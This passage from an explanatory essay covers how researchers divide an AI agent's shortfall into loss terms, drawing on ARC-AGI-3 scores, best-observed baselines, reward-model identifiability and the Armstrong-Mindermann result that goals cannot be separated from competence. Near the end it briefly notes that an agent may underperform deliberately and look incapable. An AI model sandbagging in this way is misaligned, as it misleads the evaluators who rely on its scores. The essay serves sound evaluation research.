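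Giving an agent only part of an ideal component can make it perform worse. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), a language model correctly answered 55.4% of planning questions of one type without help, 36.9% with partial evidence and 70.0% with complete evidence. Partial evidence lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, and completing the evidence raised it by 33.1, for a total gain of 14.6. Similarly, removing the optimization shortfall in the proxy example increased the total loss because the proxy was still wrong.

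### Counting kinds of mistake

Many researchers label the mistakes in an agent's records and count each kind instead of replacing components. This takes less work because it doesn't require an ideal version of any component, but the share of mistakes that are of one kind can differ from the share of lost value they cause.

Suppose a delivery robot makes 90 wrong turns, losing 1 point for each, and drops 10 parcels, losing 50 points for each. Wrong turns are 90% of its mistakes but directly account for only 90 of the 590 points lost, or 15%. If the robot dropped eight of those parcels only because it was hurrying to make up for a wrong turn, eliminating wrong turns would recover 90 + 8 × 50 = 490 points, or 83% of the loss. Eliminating drops would recover 500. The separate gains sum to 990, but eliminating both kinds of mistake would recover only 590, so the interaction is 590 − 990 = −400.

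*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into six types, such as violating a constraint, faulty logic and misusing a tool, and tests 12 models on 4,209 planning problems. When GPT-4o had to write a complete plan in advance, 80.5% of its plans were incorrect, but the rates of the six types added up to 140% because a single plan could contain several types of error. The paper separately grades the severity of a plan's faults on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.62, so many of its incorrect plans were partly right. The grade applies to the whole plan and doesn't show how much each type of error contributed. The labels can still guide repairs, because agents performed better when they carried out plans they had revised using the benchmark's diagnoses.

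Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs and sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. Planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks got longer, and the researchers conclude that larger models alone won't be enough. The counts don't establish this, because a larger model might reduce both kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues also point out that an agent may plan badly because it has forgotten a constraint, so better memory could prevent some planning errors. The labels are uncertain too. Human annotators agreed with each other at 0.61 on a sample of 40 runs, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The AI judge that labelled the failures agreed with the human labels at 0.84.

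In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. They counted mistakes in 144 successful human runs and 119 successful runs by language models with supporting software.

| Mistake | People | Later corrected | Language models | Later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief about a rule | 15 | 11 | 593 | 451 |
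| Failed plan | 1,002 | 916 | 822 | 728 |
| Slip in carrying out an action | 136 | 134 | 7 | 6 |

Failed plans make up 87% of the people's recorded mistakes. But every run in the table ended in success, so none of these mistakes made anyone lose the game, although some wasted moves. One wrong belief can also lead to several failed plans, each of which adds to the planning total. Comparing people with models is difficult because, as Liu and colleagues note, the models explicitly write down more of their beliefs. An observer can therefore find more of their wrong beliefs.

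Researchers can avoid some double counting by looking for the first error in a run. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, do this for language models that plan routes through a grid with walls. If a plan goes through a wall, the agent's position afterwards is undefined, so they treat any later errors as consequences of the first invalid move. They collected corrections for early errors in 60 training problems and added them to the model's instructions. The model then reached the goal 89% of the time on new problems, compared with 33% without the corrections. This comparison measures how much the corrections improved performance, which a count of mistakes would not.

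## Measuring the loss terms in AI systems

The worked examples so far supply every number, but researchers who study a real AI system have to estimate how well it could have done, what its designers want, what it believes and what it is trying to achieve. A loss term is *identifiable* if the available data and stated assumptions determine its size. Many terms are not identifiable, because different sets of terms can fit the same data and add up to the same gap.

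### Exact solutions and human references

In a small enough environment, researchers can calculate the optimum exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its set of games without instructions, describes mapping game levels as graphs in which each point is a state of the game and each arrow is an action. In the first level of one game, for example, random play wins with a probability of exactly 1 in 355. A complete graph also gives the smallest number of actions that can finish the level. Some levels have too many states to map completely.

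The shortest solution is an all-knowing comparator, whereas a new player has to use some actions to learn the rules. Suppose the shortest solution takes 8 actions, the median person takes 20 and the agent takes 40. The agent uses 32 more actions than the shortest solution and 20 more than the person. The 12 actions separating the person from the shortest solution include exploration that no newcomer could avoid, but the graph doesn't show how many.

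ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent against a human reference by dividing the human's number of actions by the agent's and squaring the result, so this agent scores (20/40)² = 25% on the level. The reference was originally the second-best player. ARC Prize replaced it with the median player, which is less sensitive to one lucky run, and explains the change in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. If the second-best player took 16 actions, the same agent would have scored 16% under the old rule.

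People can solve every environment in the sense that at least two of about ten testers completed each one. In ARC Prize's published data on 25 public environments, people completed the whole environment in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). A comparator based on the best people is therefore much stronger than one based on a typical person.

### The best score observed

When researchers can't calculate the optimum, they often use the best result that any tested policy achieved. If $\hat V$ is that result, $V^*$ the true optimum and $V^\pi$ the agent's value, then

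$$V^*-V^\pi=\underbrace{(\hat V-V^\pi)}_{\text{measured gap}}+\underbrace{(V^*-\hat V)}_{\text{the reference's own gap}}.$$

The second term, the reference's shortfall from the optimum, is unknown because the better alternatives may be ones that no agent has tried. Sourbut and colleagues found capability harder to estimate than alignment for the same reason. Leaving the term out lowers every agent's gap by the same amount, so differences between agents stay correct, but each loss's percentage share comes out too high. If poor memory costs an agent 2 points and the measured gap is 10, memory seems to account for 20% of the loss. If the reference is 30 points below the optimum, the true share is 5%.

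Luck can instead make the estimated gap too large. Suppose ten policies all have a true value of 50, and each measured score has a standard error of 2. The highest of the ten scores will be about 53 on average, so a typical policy appears to be 3 points worse than the best when all ten are equally good. Testing the top-scoring policy again on new tasks removes this bias.

In *Recoverability Has a Law*, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) study how language-model agents recover from failed tool calls. They define recovery regret as the agent's expected loss minus that of the optimal recovery policy. Since nobody knows the optimal policy, they replace it with a best-observed reference, which is the tested policy with the lowest average loss on the same benchmark and with the same underlying model. They propose that regret is about 10 × (1 − *ES*), where *ES* is an efficiency score that rises with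 success rate and falls with cost.

| Recovery method | *ES* | Predicted regret | Reported regret | Reported regret minus FORTIFY's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 | 5.30 |
| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 | 3.15 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 1.58 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 0 |

The predictions look very accurate, but by the stated definition the best tested method should have a regret of 0, and FORTIFY, which has the lowest regret in the comparison, has 1.87. That makes sense only if some method outside the comparison did better. If FORTIFY were the reference, the regrets would be those in the last column, and the formula would overestimate each by 1.6 to 1.9, though it would still predict the differences between methods well.

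The formula also gives zero regret only to a method that always succeeds at no cost, whereas a best-observed reference gives zero regret to the best method tested, however often it fails. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference may partly explain the close fit, and that they have not yet tried a much stronger or weaker reference.

### How a best-model baseline misled

In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model tested, and 0.20% for GPT-5.4. Measured against the best model, Opus 4.6 had no gap and GPT-5.4 had a gap of 0.3 points. Measured against the human reference of 100%, their gaps were 99.5 and 99.8 points. The best-model baseline left out almost all of the loss because all the models failed in the same environments.

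There was already evidence that these models could do better. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with supporting software that researchers had designed for games of this kind. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, though Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that this score required a special test setup. GPT-5.4 had not changed, but the gap between it and the best model had grown from 0.3 to 99.8 points in eight months.

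A model can score 100% and still fall short of the optimum. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that earlier model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Because the total score is capped at 100%, it doesn't measure how much further a model could improve.

The setup is also part of what researchers measure. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider's setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's scores depended heavily on the setup and on how much reasoning effort the testers requested:

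| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider's setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points in the standard setup but only 0.6 in the provider's, so the loss due to the setup depends on the effort level. The often-quoted comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% also mixes two levels of effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. A low score in one setup is weak evidence that a model can't reason about unfamiliar games.

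### What comparisons reveal about the true objective

For many tasks nobody can write down the true objective, so developers estimate it from people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, says that the probability of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ is

$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))}}.$$

The predicted choice between two responses to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to another leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons therefore identify the reward only up to a separate shift for each prompt.

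These shifts don't affect ordinary RLHF, because a constant added to the reward of every response to the same prompt cancels when training rescales the probabilities. But they change the learned reward's apparent errors, as adding a constant to any proxy would. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 3 and 1 and learned rewards of 5 and 2. The learned rewards seem too high by 2 and 1, but after subtracting 10 from both, they seem too low by 8 and 9.

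Researchers can remove the shift by subtracting each prompt's average. The true rewards then become 1 and −1, and the learned rewards become 1.5 and −1.5, so the learned reward exaggerates the difference between the responses by 1. Researchers can identify that error, but not the average overrating on the prompt. For the same reason, a higher average reward on coding prompts than on history prompts doesn't show that a model is better at coding.

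The shifts can also make a reward model look biased. Suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words, another has responses of 300 and 400 words, and the reward model gives all four a reward of 0. Adding 2 to both rewards for the second prompt changes no comparison within a prompt. But a line fitted to reward against length for all four responses now rises by 0.8 for every 100 words, as if the model rewarded length. Subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length from the values for its responses brings the slope back to zero.

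Two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce policies with very different losses, because the scale of the rewards also affects training. Multiplying every reward by four preserves all the rankings but has the same effect on training as dividing the penalty strength $\lambda$ by four. In the example from Gans, doing this at $\lambda=0.02$ would lower true acceptance from 0.850 to 0.555.

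Even a correctly centred and scaled reward can look accurate on existing responses and fail on those that training produces. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small language model, its responses became shorter, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They prove that no score calculated on a fixed distribution of responses can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the researchers know the true reward of each response. Overrating concerns the responses that the trained model gives, so researchers have to measure it on those responses. None of the 30 published bias-mitigation studies that Lamparth and colleagues examined reported enough evidence to show that its method had worked.

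### Beliefs

An agent's choices depend on both its beliefs and its goals, so the same choice can support different estimates of each. The agent that leaves its umbrella at home may think the probability of rain is 0.2 when it is 0.4. Or it may know the correct probability but value a wet walk at 3 instead of 0, which makes going without the umbrella worth 7.2 and taking it worth 6.8. The agent loses 0.8 by the original objective either way, but the loss comes from a wrong belief in the first case and a different goal in the second.

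A side bet can help separate them. If a ticket pays one dollar when it rains, the first agent should pay up to 20 cents for it and the second up to 40. This works only if the agent wants money and bets competently. Researchers can instead question the agent or examine its internal activity, but in the belief-action gap study those two methods sometimes gave different results about what the model knew.

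### Goals and competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't separate an agent's preferences from its irrationality using behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward is.

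The theorem holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, so recording more behaviour doesn't help. For example, suppose a robot always turns left at a junction, and its designers want it to turn right. They value right at 1 and left at 0. Two very different agents would behave this way:

| | Competent, opposite goal | Incompetent, designers' goal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's value for left | 1 | 0 |
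| Agent's value for right | 0 | 1 |
| Agent's rule | Pick the action it values most | Pick the action it values least |
| Choice | Left | Left |
| Underrating | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy margin | −1 | 0 |
| Optimization shortfall | 0 | 1 |
| Overrating | 1 | 0 |
| Total loss | 1 | 1 |

The last five rows use the proxy identity, with the agent's own goal as the proxy. The two agents have the same behaviour and total loss, but every loss term is different. Teaching the second agent to choose what it values most would eliminate its loss. The first agent already does that, so eliminating its loss would require changing its goal.

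The two explanations in the table are about equally simple, so preferring the simplest one does little to help choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns one agent into the other, and this adds little to the program's length.

Some of the simplest explanations of an agent's behavior are uninformative. One assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Describing it takes little more than describing the agent's policy, which any explanation must be able to reproduce. It implies that the agent never makes a mistake. If the reward is negated and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, the explanation instead implies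 that the agent makes the worst possible choice at every step.

These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly, since somebody could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of human preferences would be more complex than the empty explanations, so a preference for simplicity would count against the true account. They cite how detailed human biases are. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

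### What can narrow the possibilities

Amin and Singh showed that observing an optimal agent in enough known environments can determine its reward, apart from its scale and an added constant. Suppose a robot turns left down a blue corridor that leads to a charger. If someone moves the charger to the right and the robot follows it, the robot was not simply attracted to the corridor. But a robot that wants to avoid the charger, and always picks the action it values least, would follow the charger too. Observing an agent in new environments can therefore show which features affect its choices, but not whether it is succeeding or failing by its own standards.

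Researchers can settle that question by stating assumptions about the agent's rationality. Many assume that an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$. If the robot turns left 90% of the time and right otherwise, this assumption implies that it values left ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than right. The estimate is precise, but it is wrong if the agent errs systematically. For example, someone who oversleeps every morning would appear to value sleep more than being on time.

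A weaker assumption is that the agent does better than chance at achieving its own goal. This rules out the incompetent agent in the table, but it doesn't show which individual choices in a longer record were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

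Researchers can also vary the incentives. If an agent scores 40% on a test and then 90% on an equally hard one when a high score earns it something, lack of ability probably doesn't explain the first score, whatever the agent wants. A low score is weaker evidence about ability, because deliberate underperformance can look like inability. Varying the incentives can also rule out specific explanations, such as a fixed habit of turning left. But the theorem still applies, because it holds even if the observer knows how the agent would respond to every incentive.

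The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't cover evidence from inside the agent. Two networks that act alike may calculate their actions differently, and an experiment that changes an internal quantity may show what it controls, but researchers still have to interpret that quantity. Suppose a network assigns a number to each action and picks the action with the lowest number. The number could be a value that an incompetent agent is trying to maximize, or a penalty that a competent agent is minimizing. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence about what the number represents, such as how it changes when the agent gets closer to something it appears to seek.

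Researchers can measure the total gap even when the agent's goals are ambiguous. An observer can establish that both robots lose 1 by the designers' objective without knowing either robot's goal. Only dividing the gap into loss terms, and therefore choosing a repair, requires further assumptions.

### What a study should report

Readers can interpret a study's loss terms only if it states the following:

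- **Comparator.** Is it an exact optimum, a human reference or the best observed score, and how did the researchers estimate it? If it is a best observed score, the study should say which policies were candidates and whether the researchers tested the winner again.
- **Conditions.** What tools, memory, reasoning effort and number of actions did the agent and the comparator have? ARC Prize now labels each ARC-AGI-3 result with its setup and reports the two setups separately.
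- **Objective.** What are the units, how did the researchers centre and scale any learned reward, and did they measure its errors on the trained agent's own responses? If they count variation as loss, they also need evidence that the task was unambiguous.
- **Beliefs and goals.** How did the researchers infer them, what did they assume about the agent's competence, and how much do the terms change under another plausible assumption?
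- **Decomposition.** Which intermediate policies or scores did they use, in what order, and how large are the interactions? Is the sum exact or an upper bound?
- **Uncertainty.** What is the margin of error for each term, including any interaction?

GPT-6 Astra's results show what such a report might look like. At maximum effort in the standard setup, the model scored 62.7%, which is 37.3 points below the maximum. Switching to the provider's setup recovered 35.9 of those points and left 1.4. At low effort, the same switch recovered 80.5 of 82.5 points. These terms are differences between measured scores, so calculating them requires no assumptions about what the model believes or wants. They don't show how much of the loss in the standard setup came from forgetting the rules of a game and how much from failing to work them out. Separating the two would require another experiment, such as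 one that gives the model a correct list of the rules at every step.
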